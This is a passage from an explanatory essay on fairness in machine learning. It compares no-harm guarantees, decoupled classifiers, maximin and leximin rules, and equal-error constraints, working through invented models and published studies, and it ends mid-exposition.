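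On this view, meeting the condition is necessary for a just change but not sufficient. Suppose that two groups have utilities of 10 and 5, and that a new model would change them to 0 and 6. The condition allows this change because the second group, which started out worse off, gains, even though the lowest utility in the population falls from 5 to 0. The condition also allows the change back from (0, 6) to (10, 5), since the group at 6 loses and the group at 0 gains. Because it allows the change in both directions, it can't be used to decide which model is better. It only excludes changes in which some group loses and no group that started out worse off gains.

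The condition also doesn't ensure efficiency. It allows the move from Model 1 to Model 3, where C gains 6 points, even though under Model 2 C would gain 8 and the other groups would lose less. A developer who cares about the worst-off therefore needs to combine the condition with an efficiency requirement and a rule for comparing the models that remain.

### No group worse off than before

Some fairness methods lower the accuracy of the groups they were supposed to help. Others level down, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes as arbitrarily degrading performance for advantaged groups in order to reduce a disparity. Baumann identified cases in which constraints meant to promote fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off. The baseline guarantee is a direct response to such results. If $h_0$ is the reference model, a new model $h$ must satisfy

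$$R_s(h) \le R_s(h_0) \text{ for every group } s.$$

Researchers usually measure harm against the model that ordinary training produces. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses this baseline for a range of systems, including large models that process both images and text.

This guarantee is hard to meet. With Model 1 as the baseline, none of the other four models meets it, because each is less accurate for group A. More generally, if ordinary training were perfect, any model in the same set with different group risks would be worse for at least one group. To meet the guarantee, a developer has to exploit the imperfections of real training or find models outside the original set.

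One way to enlarge the set is to use *decoupled classifiers*, which means training a separate classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) for each group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) studies such systems. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, set out when using separate classifiers is in every group's interest. They had medicine in mind, where doctors already take age and sex into account and have a duty to do good and avoid harm.

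In their invented example, whatever predicts a positive outcome in group A predicts a negative one in group B. The training data has 604 examples from A and 600 from B. A single classifier that ignores group membership fits the pattern in A, the slightly larger group, and misclassifies 33% of A and 67% of B. Requiring equal accuracy raises A's error rate to 50% and lowers B's to 50%. Training a separate classifier for each group gives an error rate of only 33% in both.

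Giving a single model each person's group as an extra input isn't always enough. A linear model adds up a fixed contribution from each input, so it can't represent a feature that raises the chance of a positive outcome in one group and lowers it in the other, whereas separate linear models for the two groups can.

Ustun and colleagues require two guarantees, which they call *rationality* and *envy-freeness*. Let $h_s$ be the classifier for group $s$, and let $h_0$ now be the *pooled* classifier, trained on everyone's data without group membership. The guarantees are

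$$R_s(h_s) \le R_s(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(h_s) \le R_s(h_t) \text{ for all groups } s \text{ and } t.$$

Rationality is the baseline guarantee with the pooled classifier as the reference. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better with another group's classifier. If both hold, a group as a whole has no reason to hide or misreport its membership, although some individual members might still do better with a different classifier. Neither guarantee limits the gap in risk between groups, because each compares a group's risk only with the same group's risk under other classifiers.

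Envy-freeness comes from economic theories of fair division. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) had already applied it to classifiers, along with a guarantee that each group benefits more than it would under a classifier that satisfies parity.

With unlimited data, the best classifier for each group would meet both of Ustun and colleagues' guarantees automatically. With limited data, a classifier for a small group may learn accidental patterns and do worse than the pooled one. Ustun and colleagues proved that both guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group's number of training examples, $n_s$, satisfies

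$$n_s \ge \frac{64 \ln |H| + 4 \ln (2|S|^2/\delta)}{\hat{\varepsilon}_s^2}.$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of candidate classifiers, $|S|$ is the number of groups, and $\hat{\varepsilon}_s$, which must be positive, is the smallest margin by which the group's own classifier beats the alternatives on the training data. With 1,000 candidates, four groups, a 5-point margin and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires about 187,000 examples per group. That number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary in practice. Still, few small groups would have enough examples for the guarantee to apply.

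Their method therefore uses the data to determine how finely to divide people. It starts with the pooled classifier and splits the population by one attribute at a time, such as sex or age, training new classifiers for the parts. One arrangement might have a classifier for young men, one for older men and one for all women. The method then tests each arrangement on held-out data and discards any in which a group does significantly better with the pooled classifier or another group's classifier. From the remaining arrangements, it chooses the one with the lowest worst-group error.

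The researchers tried this on five data sets about income, sleep apnoea, lung cancer and repeat offending. The version that directly minimised the number of errors had no detectable violations of either guarantee on any of the test sets. Two simpler ways of training a separate classifier for each group led to up to three violations per data set. The largest improvement for any group ranged from 2.2 percentage points on one of the repeat-offending data sets to 30.8 on the sleep apnoea data set. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew on two data sets and shrank on three.

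These results are promising, but "no detectable violations" is weaker than "no harm". The test counts a group as better off with its assigned classifier until the data show otherwise, and small groups rarely have enough data to show it. The test is therefore least likely to detect harm in the groups that decoupling is most likely to harm. The method also uses people's group membership to make predictions, which the law may forbid in some settings. Ustun and colleagues consider parity more suitable for hiring and sentencing, where treating groups differently may itself be wrongful discrimination.

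### Later versions of the guarantee

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, extend the guarantees of rationality and envy-freeness to groups that an algorithm finds in the data. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, extend decoupling to images. They found that separate classifiers are often not enough if all groups share the same internal description of an image, so their system also learns different descriptions for different groups. It then compares each group's specialised model with the ordinary one on separate validation data, and uses the ordinary model for any group where it does better.

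The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. On images of skin lesions, the AUC for the worst-served age group was 75.1% with ordinary training, 73.7% with plain decoupled classifiers and 76.0% with the new system. On eye scans for glaucoma, where the numbers of men and women were nearly equal, plain decoupling did best, with an AUC of 84.2% for the worst-served sex, compared with 81.2% for the new system and 80.5% for ordinary training. The system's no-harm check may also fail if future patients differ from those in the validation data.

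One of the glaucoma trials produced a model that met the baseline guarantee without being efficient. The specialised models would have raised AUC for both sexes, from 80.5% to 82.2% for one and from 82.0% to 83.1% for the other. A version of the system designed to narrow the gap used the specialised model only for the sex with the lower starting AUC and kept the ordinary model for the other. Neither sex fell below its baseline, but one missed an improvement that would not have lowered the other's AUC.

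In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) instead accept a wider gap between groups if overall performance rises and no group does worse than under the initial model. In their tests on chest X-rays, a model that received each patient's race as an input improved the detection of lung lesions for every racial group assessed, but widened the gap between groups. A model trained to remove information about race narrowed the gap but left at least one group worse off. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than five positive or five negative cases, for which estimates would be poor, so the results can't rule out harm to the smallest groups.

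Positive-sum fairness does little to direct improvements to the people who need them most. A developer could move from Model 4 to Model 2, where A gains 2 points and B gains 4, or to Model 5, where A gains 6 and B gains nothing. Neither move harms anyone, and Model 5 has the higher average because A is the largest group. A developer who follows the positive-sum approach therefore has reason to choose Model 5. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour larger groups and does not make a model fair by egalitarian standards.

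### No loss on average

"Harmless" can also mean that average performance does not fall. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask how far a developer can reduce disparities under this constraint. Among the models with the lowest average loss, they look for the one whose losses vary least from person to person, which requires no group labels. They found large improvements when models predicted a quantity, but usually not when models sorted people into categories.

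A change can be "harmless" in this sense and still cause serious losses for a group. Moving from Model 2 to Model 1 raises average accuracy from 86.2% to 90.0% but lowers group C's from 78% to 70%. Someone who reasons as Harsanyi did might accept this, since a person with an equal chance of being any user would prefer Model 1. But it is misleading to tell the members of group C that the change is harmless. The average guarantee limits the overall accuracy lost to a fairness measure, but not how that loss is distributed among groups.

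### Is it a harm to lose an unfair advantage?

Whether a model meets the baseline guarantee depends on the baseline. Models 2, 4 and 5 all meet it if the baseline is Model 3, but none of them does if the baseline is Model 1. A developer could make almost any model look harmless by comparing it with a bad enough alternative. Even methods with similar names use different baselines. Tan and colleagues describe one that compares a model with earlier stages of its own training, and they found that this method sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

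A crude baseline leaves more room for compromise. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat groups as bargaining over a shared model. If they fail to agree, they all get a simple default $h_0$, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. A group's *relative improvement* is the share of its possible gain over the default that a model achieves:

$$\rho_s(h) = \frac{R_s(h_0) - R_s(h)}{R_s(h_0) - R_s(h_s^*)},$$

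where $h_s^*$ is the best available model for group $s$. The developer chooses the model with the highest minimum $\rho_s$. If the default is among the available models, no group can end up below it, because the default gives every group a score of zero and the chosen model's lowest score must be at least as high.

Han and colleagues used age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Minimax regret, which here minimises the largest gap between a group's risk and the lowest risk it could have, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers at −74%, worse off than under the default. The rule Han and colleagues proposed gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

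Even such a default favors some groups over others. In the earlier loan example, a default that predicts the overall repayment rate for everyone is much closer to the large group's actual rate than to the small group's.

Harm is harder to judge when the baseline is itself unjust. Suppose a clinic uses Model 1, which serves group C badly because the training data included too few of its members. Switching to Model 2 would help C but reduce accuracy for A and B. Would the switch harm A and B, or only remove an advantage they should never have had?

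One answer is that it harms them. If Model 2 misses a cancer that Model 1 would have found in a group A patient, the change has made her worse off, whatever was wrong with the old training data. She did not choose that data, and her correct diagnosis would not have deprived anyone in group C of one. If the clinic can help C without exposing her to this risk, such as by collecting more data or training a separate model, it has a strong reason to do so.

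The other answer is that people can't complain about losing an unjustified advantage. In Ustun and colleagues' example, the pooled classifier serves A twice as well as B only because A has four more training examples. Eight more examples from B would have reversed the result. If the law forbids using group membership, so that B can gain only if A loses, the baseline guarantee would keep B at a 67% error rate because of this accident. The guarantee also makes fairness depend on which model is released first. Once a developer releases Model 1, 2 or 5, the guarantee rules out the other two.

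The second answer is more convincing as a guide to which changes a developer may make. It lets us accept that group A is worse off under Model 2 while denying that being worse off always gives a group a veto. The clinic can admit the loss under the no-harm condition and justify it to A by pointing to C's larger gain from a worse starting point. But the first answer is right that the loss is real, and an unjust starting point does not make a missed cancer less serious. Where separate models or better data can help C without making A worse off, the clinic should not ask A to bear the loss.

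## Breaking ties: from maximin to leximin

The no-harm condition must be paired with a rule for choosing among models. Maximin alone is not enough, because it ranks Models 2, 4 and 5 equally even though Model 2 dominates Model 4.

Maximin therefore satisfies a weak version of the Pareto principle but not a strong one. Under *weak Pareto*, one model is better than another if it is better for every group. Maximin satisfies this because the lowest utility rises when every utility rises. Under *strong Pareto*, a model is better than any model it dominates. Maximin fails this because a model can dominate another without helping the worst-off group. Han and colleagues point out that minimax regret can also select a dominated model.

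How often ties arise depends partly on the loss. Squared error is *strictly convex*, so a prediction halfway between two others has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Suppose two models tie for the lowest worst-group risk and make different predictions in every group. A model that always predicts halfway between them would have a risk below the tied figure in every group, so such a tie is impossible if that model is available. This argument doesn't apply to the right-or-wrong loss, which is not convex, or to a developer who must pick from a short list of finished models.

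### Three ways to choose among tied models

The most modest repair is Martinez and colleagues' restriction to efficient models, which removes Model 4 but leaves Models 2 and 5 tied.

A developer could instead pick the tied model with the highest average accuracy, which is Model 5. According to *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, earlier work on minimax fairness broke ties this way. The result is always efficient, because any model that dominated it would also be among the tied models and have a higher average.

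The remaining option is *leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin. We sort each model's utilities from lowest to highest and compare the lists one position at a time, as in alphabetical order. The better model is the one with the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ.

| | Lowest | Second lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 78 | 84 | 88 |
| Model 4 | 78 | 80 | 86 |
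| Model 5 | 78 | 80 | 92 |

Leximin picks Model 2 because 84 is higher than 80. Among 1,000 users, Model 2 makes 8 fewer mistakes than Model 5 for group B and 28 more for group A.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* asks why a developer should stop caring about the disadvantaged after settling only one group's error. Whether this is a good objection to using the average depends on why one adopts maximin. If it is because people who are worse off have a stronger claim, B has a stronger claim than A, since B is behind under both models. If it is only to secure the highest possible minimum, all three models achieve that, and the 20 extra mistakes are hard to justify.

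### Why leximin never breaks the no-harm condition

Using the average to break ties can conflict with the no-harm condition, because it favours the move from Model 2 to Model 5. Leximin never favours a change that breaks the condition.

If a change breaks the condition, some group $i$ falls from $u_i$ to $v_i$, and no group that started below $i$ gains. For any level below $u_i$, the groups at or below it before the change all started below $i$, so none of them gained and all are still at or below it afterwards. The number of groups at or below such a level therefore never falls, and at the level $v_i$ it rises, because group $i$ has joined them.

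The sorted lists must differ somewhere at or below $v_i$. At the first position where they differ, the new number must be lower, because a higher number would mean that some count had fallen. So the change makes things worse under leximin. In the move from Model 2 to Model 5, for example, the number of groups at or below 80% rises from one to two. Every improvement under leximin therefore meets the no-harm condition.

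The converse fails because the no-harm condition does not depend on the losing group's final utility. The earlier change from utilities of (10, 5) to (0, 6) meets the condition, but leximin rejects it. If the losing group had fallen only to 7, leximin would have approved the change.

### Why Rawls expected few ties

The economist Amartya Sen defined leximin in a 1970 book, in response to Rawls's early work. He gave it this short name a few years later, for brevity, as he explains in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). Rawls cites Sen's book when he states the same rule, which he calls the *lexical difference principle*, but he thought real societies would hardly ever need it.

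Rawls usually assumes that a society is *close-knit*. As Mandle (2014) explains in *Chain connection*, this means that any change to one social position also changes all the others, for better or worse. No change can then leave the worst-off exactly where they were, so ties do not arise. Rawls admits that this assumption could fail, but he isn't worried because he thinks that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help the worst-off too.

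That is plausible for income, because a government can tax a gain and spend the money on poorer people. Accuracy is harder to share. A hospital can't take some of group A's correct diagnoses and give them to group C, although it could spend money it saves on collecting more data about C. A group may also have reached the lowest error that any available model can achieve for it, in which case all models that reach this limit tie, whatever they do for everyone else. Rawls's reason for ignoring ties is therefore weaker for models than for economies. The five invented models are not close-knit, because moving from Model 4 to Model 5 changes only A's accuracy.

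His other simplifying assumption, *chain connection*, is that a change that benefits both the worst-off and the best-off also benefits everyone in between. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this clearly false and gave the example of cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, reply that the assumption doesn't apply to this case, because the cuts hurt the worst-off.

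Shenoy and Martin also proved that, under chain connection, maximin gives the same result as choosing the efficient option with the smallest gap between the best-off and the worst-off. The two rules disagreed in the earlier example of a sixth model. Moving from that model to Model 2 helps A and C but lowers B by a point, and chain connection rules out such changes.

Rawls did not base the difference principle on either assumption. Chain connection does not prevent ties anyway. Among the five models, every move that benefits both A and C also benefits B, yet three of the models tie.

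### The axioms behind leximin

Economists have also defended leximin by listing axioms, or conditions that a fair ranking should meet, and proving that only leximin meets them all. The original theorems are about individuals, but the axioms in the table are worded for groups.

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The ranking of two models depends only on the groups' utilities under those two | Minimax regret, which also depends on the best model for each group |
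| Strong Pareto | A model ranks above any model it dominates | Maximin without a tie-break |
| Anonymity | Exchanging the utilities of two groups makes no difference | Average accuracy weighted by group size |
| Hammond equity | If two groups disagree and the rest are unaffected, the group that is worse off under both models prevails | Any average of the groups' utilities |
| Separability | A group whose utility is the same under every model does not affect the ranking | Choosing the smallest gap between groups |
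| Co-ordinality | The ranking depends on who is better off than whom, but not by how much | Any average of the groups' utilities |
| Minimal equity | The rule is not *leximax*, which gives priority to the best-off | Leximax |

Hammond equity takes its name from the economist Peter Hammond. It covers cases where only groups $i$ and $j$ are affected and

$$u_i < v_i < v_j < u_j,$$

and it requires us to prefer the new utilities $v$ to the old utilities $u$. Moving from Model 5 to Model 2 is such a case, because C is unaffected, B rises from 80% to 84%, and A falls from 92% to 88%. The inequality also keeps the losing group ahead of the gaining one, so it does not cover the change from (10, 5) to (0, 6).

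D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies the first four axioms and can rank any possible set of utilities. They credit the argument to Hammond, who published his own version in 1976. The main idea is to break a conflict among many groups into a series of conflicts between two. Take the move from Model 1 (94, 86, 70) to Model 2 (88, 84, 78), where A and B both lose and C gains:

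- Hammond equity favours (94, 83, 74) over Model 1, because C gains and B, which is still ahead of C, loses.
- Hammond equity favours (87, 83, 77) over (94, 83, 74), because C gains again and A loses.
- Strong Pareto favours Model 2 over (87, 83, 77), because every group gains.

Model 2 must therefore rank above Model 1. The two models in the middle need not exist, because the axioms apply to any utilities a model could have.

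The same steps would work with a hundred groups, where even a tiny gain to C would outweigh losses to the other 99. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this "extremism", and Sen thought that leximin's least acceptable feature arises in the step from two people to many. But the step is hard to avoid, because Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that a rule that follows leximin whenever only two people are affected must follow it in every case if it satisfies independence and can rank any set of utilities.

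A critic therefore has to reject one of the axioms, and Hammond equity is the hardest to defend. It implies that we should cut one group's accuracy from 95% to 51% to raise another's from 50% to 50.1%. Someone who thinks the size of gains and losses matters can reject this without considering cases with more groups. Anonymity is also harder to defend for groups than for individuals, because it gives a group of 100 people the same weight as a group of 700.

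D'Aspremont and Gevers gave a second proof that replaces Hammond equity with the last three axioms in the table. Its most important assumption is co-ordinality, under which we can tell that one group is better off than another but can't compare the size of their gains. They also showed that if we keep independence, strong Pareto and anonymity but assume instead that we can compare gains but not levels, the only possible rule is the utilitarian one of maximising the total.

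This second proof gives a developer little reason to prefer leximin. Anyone who measures accuracy can compare both levels and gains, and has no need to discard either. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought it natural to allow both kinds of comparison if we allow any. Co-ordinality becomes more attractive if accuracy poorly reflects how much people benefit. We might be confident that group C is worse off than group A without knowing whether a 4-point gain would benefit both equally.

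### Training a model by leximin

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), by Emily Diana and colleagues, appears to be the first work to apply leximin to models whose errors have to be estimated from data. It states the rule in losses. Start with the full set of available models, $H_{(0)} = H$. At each step $j$, find the lowest value that the $j$th-highest group risk can take, and keep only the models that achieve it:

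$$\gamma_j = \min_{h \in H_{(j-1)}} R_{[j]}(h), \qquad H_{(j)} = \{h \in H_{(j-1)} : R_{[j]}(h) = \gamma_j\},$$

where $R_{[j]}(h)$ is the $j$th-highest group risk of model $h$. Among the five invented models, the first step gives $\gamma_1 = 22\%$ and keeps Models 2, 4 and 5. The second gives $\gamma_2 = 16\%$ and keeps only Model 2.

This definition is very sensitive to small mistakes. Diana and colleagues give an example with two classifiers and three groups. The first classifier has group errors of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the second has errors of $(0.5 + 2\alpha, 0, 0.5)$, where $\alpha$ is tiny and positive. The developer may also choose between them at random for each prediction. Any use of the second classifier raises the first group's error above 0.5, so exact leximin uses only the first classifier, and the third-highest error is 0.

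Now suppose the developer slightly overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error, as $0.5 + \alpha$. An even mix of the two classifiers meets this target, with errors of $(0.5 + \alpha, 0.25, 0.25)$. The second-highest error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the third-highest jumps from 0 to 0.25. The jump stays about the same size however small $\alpha$ is. Error rates estimated from a finite data set are slightly wrong, so the leximin solution for the training data may be very different from the solution for the whole population.

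The example also shows that leximin can be oddly sensitive to tiny differences in error. If $\alpha$ were exactly zero, leximin would choose the even mix. With any positive $\alpha$, it leaves the second group with an error of 0.5 to spare the first group an increase, even one too small to detect.

Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of leximin that allows some slack at each step. A model qualifies if it comes close to the target at every step for at least one choice of small slacks. Both the first classifier and the even mix qualify, so a small estimation error no longer disqualifies an acceptable model.

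Diana and colleagues also replace the $j$th-highest error with the sum of the $j$ highest errors, which makes the problem easier to solve. Two models with errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a second-highest error of 0, but an even mix of them has a second-highest error of 0.25. A limit on the second-highest error can therefore allow two models but forbid their mixture, in which case standard optimisation methods do not work. A limit on the sum of the highest errors does not have this problem. With no slack, the two definitions select the same models, because the earlier steps have already fixed the sum of the first $j-1$ errors. Diana and colleagues do not know exactly how the definitions are related when there is slack.

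Their algorithm first finds the lowest possible worst-group error, then the lowest sum of the two highest group errors that keeps the worst error within that limit, and so on. It solves each step as a game between a learner and an auditor. For linear and logistic regression, it is guaranteed to find an approximately leximin model in a reasonable time. For classifiers in general, it produces a random mixture of models, and the guarantee requires a good method for ordinary training on weighted examples. Unlike training a separate classifier for each group, this approach allows groups to overlap, so one person can count as a woman, an older person and a member of an ethnic minority.

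The guarantee extends to new data, but with more slack. If every model's training error for every group is within $\beta$ of its population error, a model that is approximately leximin on the training data with slack $\alpha$ is approximately leximin for the population with slack $\alpha + 2\ell\beta$, where $\ell$ is the number of steps. With three steps and errors accurate to one percentage point, the slack grows by 6 points, which is more than the 4-point difference used to choose between Models 2 and 5.

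The paper proves these results but does not test the algorithm on real data. For classifiers, the guarantee also requires an enormous amount of computation. With 10,000 people, a smallest group of 1,000 and a slack of 0.05, the formula in the proof gives about 50 trillion rounds of the game in the first step alone. A developer could stop much sooner, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Recent alternatives

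Some later work applies leximin to different quantities or approximates it differently. *Fairly Wired* (2025) uses it to allocate electricity, which is not a learning problem. An allocation counts as approximately leximin there if leximin ranks it at least as high as every alternative after the alternative's utilities are all multiplied by a factor such as 0.95. This definition would be too lenient for choosing models. Model 3's lowest accuracy of 76% is above 95% of 78%, so the comparison would stop there and Model 3 would pass, even though Model 2 dominates it.

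Han and colleagues (2026) apply leximin to relative improvement, the share of its possible gain that each group receives. With more than two groups, choosing the model with the highest minimum share can again produce ties and dominated models. Leximin selects a single set of group risks, which is always Pareto efficient. They leave open how to compute it quickly, which becomes harder as the number of groups grows.

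A developer can also avoid strict priorities altogether. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* offers a formula that moves gradually from the average to the worst case. Its version for $m$ groups minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s} e^{\lambda R_s(h)}\right).$$

This score is nearly the plain average of the group risks when $\lambda$ is close to zero, and nearly the highest group risk when $\lambda$ is very large. It satisfies strong Pareto at every positive $\lambda$, because a lower risk for any group always improves the score. Model 2 has the best score among the five invented models at every positive $\lambda$.

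In the example with two classifiers, if $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 10, the formula selects an almost even mix. The first group's error rises by about 0.001, the second group's falls by about 0.25, and the third group's rises by about 0.25. This seems more reasonable than exact leximin, which chooses based on the 0.001 difference alone. But the developer has to choose $\lambda$, and so decide how much a gain to a better-off group should count against a loss to a worse-off one.

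## Equal error rates compared with the best worst case

Leximin and the other tie-breaking rules all start from the group a model serves worst. Many other fairness methods instead require the same error rate for every group. Developers can meet this requirement by lowering the high error rates, as they usually hope to do, or by raising the low ones, which is often easier.

### The dominance proof

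A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model with equal group risks. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give the argument, which is short. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest worst-group risk that any available model achieves, let $h^*$ be a model that achieves it, and let $h_E$ be a model with the same risk $e$ for every group. No group's risk under $h^*$ is above $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ is the highest of them. The highest group risk under $h_E$ is $e$, and no available model has a highest group risk below $\gamma$, so $e$ is at least $\gamma$. Therefore

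$$R_s(h^*) \le \gamma \le e = R_s(h_E) \text{ for every group } s.$$

This is why the minimax models among the five invented ones, Models 2, 4 and 5, all dominate Model 3.

The proof assumes that both models come from the same set and that the developer has found an exact minimax model. If training misses the minimax value by one percentage point, a group could do up to one point worse than it would under equal risks. The proof also covers only equality in the risk that the developer is minimising, and not other criteria such as demographic parity, which concerns the rate of positive decisions.

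Equalizing error rates sometimes requires no extra error. Suppose there are two groups and the developer can mix models at random, as Diana and colleagues allow. If one group had a higher risk than the other, mixing in a little of a model that serves it better would lower that risk. So under a minimax model, either the two risks are equal or the worse-served group already has the lowest risk that any available model can give it. Equality requires extra error only in the second case. With more than two groups, some risks are usually equal and others lower. On data about crime in US communities, the minimax model had nearly the same error for three of the four groups and a slightly lower error for communities where white residents were the largest group.

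### Why unequal noise makes equality costly

Groups can have different limits because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, split a group's expected error into three parts. *Noise* ($N$) arises when people with identical inputs have different outcomes. *Bias* ($B$), in the statistical sense, arises when a type of model can't fit the true pattern. *Variance* ($V$) arises from the accidents of a particular training sample, which make a model less accurate on new cases. With suitable weights on the parts, the gap between groups $s$ and $t$ is

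$$|(N_s + B_s + V_s) - (N_t + B_t + V_t)|.$$

More data can reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Only new inputs that help tell people apart can reduce noise.

Suppose that 90% of the loan applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B would repay, and that nothing in their records shows which ones. The most accurate prediction is that everyone will repay, which is wrong for 10% of A and 30% of B. No model can do better for B with these records. To equalise the error rates, the lender must predict default for a quarter of A's applicants, chosen at random. It then refuses 25 of every 100 applicants from A, of whom 22 or 23 would have repaid. Group B's error rate is still 30%, so maximin alone ranks the two models equally, even though the original dominates the equal-error model by having a lower error rate for A and the same rate for B.

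### Equal errors on real data

Diana and colleagues compared the two aims on COMPAS, a data set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. They predicted which of 4,904 people would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under the minimax model, the highest group error was about 32.5% and the lowest about 29.5%. When an algorithm enforced equal errors with the same type of classifier, every group had an error of 38% to 39%. Even the groups with the highest error under the minimax model did at least 5 percentage points worse when errors were equalised.

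Once the worst-served groups have reached the minimax value, a developer can equalize error rates only by raising the other groups' errors. In principle this could leave the worst-served groups unaffected, but each person in this data set belongs to both a racial group and a sex group, so adding errors to one group also adds them to others. The equal-error algorithm produced a model that was worse for everyone.

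The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Diana and colleagues measured these errors on the training data, and neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best classifier under zero-one loss. A better search might have found an equal-error model with lower errors.

Their comparison on bicycle rentals in Seoul avoids the problem of imperfect search, because linear regression has an exact solution. The model predicted hourly rentals, and the groups were the four seasons. Moving from the minimax model to equal errors raised the error for winter and autumn to that of the seasons with the highest error and changed nothing else. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are people.

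### Image classifiers that became worse for every group

Modern image classifiers can fit their training data almost perfectly. Every group then has a training error near zero, so a requirement of equal training errors is already met and has no effect. Most image data sets also record only one label per picture, which hides any noise in the labels. According to Zietlow and colleagues, the remaining gap in error between groups is mostly a difference in variance, and a developer can measure it only on held-out data.

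Yet many methods that never use such data still narrow the gap. Zietlow and colleagues explain that making a model worse can improve its fairness score, because a classifier that guesses at random or gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

They tested published methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute and 13 labels to predict. The methods included oversampling, penalties for unfairness and training that removes information about sex. All of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups, and the better-served group lost more. All but one also lowered recall, the share of true positive cases that a model finds.

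Their own method generates new training images by blending similar faces. With 10,000 original images, it raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-served group from 85.7% to 85.9%. Both gains are tiny, and the recall gap widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. A developer who judged models by that gap would have rejected the method, even though it raised accuracy both on average and for the worse-served group.

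The result was different when they divided people into four groups by sex and by whether the label applied to them. With 160,000 images and extra synthetic examples for whichever group was doing worst, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The gap in recall between the sexes also shrank, as a by-product, from 22.0 to 12.3 points.

Simpler models can also end up dominated. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regression models to predict employment from three samples of US survey data. They added a *fairness penalty*, a term that increases the training loss when the model treats people less equally, and varied its strength. In all three samples, the penalty produced models that another model could beat for both men and women.

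Their remedy keeps the parity measure but applies it only to Pareto-efficient models. An inner step trains a model to minimise a weighted average of the group losses, which under mild conditions makes the model efficient. An outer step adjusts the weights until the parity measure is as good as possible. The method extends the rule in *Fairness With Minimal Harm* from gaps in risk to other measures of fairness. Like that rule, it doesn't guarantee the best result for the worst-served group.

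### Why preserving accuracy leads to levelling down

Parity requires error rates to be equal but doesn't specify how low they must be. A model satisfies equal recall if it finds 90% of the cancers in every group, or 20%, or none. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the parity requirement, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* identifies this combination of parity and accuracy maximisation as the cause of levelling down.

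The paper's main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and that the system identifies 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The clinic can find more cancers among Black patients by switching its least confident "low risk" predictions to "high risk":

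- Finding 10 more cancers among Black patients causes 15 more false alarms, which adds 5 errors overall.
- Finding another 10 requires changing more confident predictions and causes 40 more false alarms, which adds 30 errors.
- Missing 10 more cancers among white patients prevents 5 false alarms, which adds 5 errors.

The clinic can equalise recall at 80% by taking the first two steps, which adds 35 errors, or at 70% by taking the first and third, which adds 10. A method that maximises accuracy subject to parity selects 70% because it adds fewer errors. The clinic then misses cancers in ten white patients that the original system would have caught, although the gain for Black patients did not depend on missing them.

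The researchers tested whether common software behaves this way by running example code from two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn, they enforced three parity measures in turn on census income data, using decision trees deep enough to treat men and women differently. Each time, the rate being equalized rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one, which was men under demographic parity and equal true positive rates, and women under equal true negative rates. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern, while some of that toolkit's other examples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

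A fall in one group's rate does not prove levelling down, because the other group's gain may have required it. This is hard to check in standard reports because they give only the difference between the two rates, so a reader can't tell who gained or lost.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group's recall, precision or selection rate to reach a chosen level. Lowering a better-served group's rate does not by itself help meet such a constraint, so a developer has no reason to do it unless raising another group's rate requires it.

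On the census data, the researchers compared three ways of raising the rate at which a model gave women a positive prediction:

- Ordinary demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's until they met.
- Full levelling up raised the women's rate to the men's original rate, at a larger cost in accuracy.
- Partial levelling up raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary parity had, and left the men's rate alone.

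Partial levelling up was more accurate than ordinary parity and just as good for women by this measure. This result is stronger evidence than the toolkit tests because it shows that the men's loss was unnecessary. However, the main demonstration used training data, and results on new data would be noisier.

Diana and colleagues use the same idea for group risk. Their method minimises average risk subject to a cap on each group's risk:

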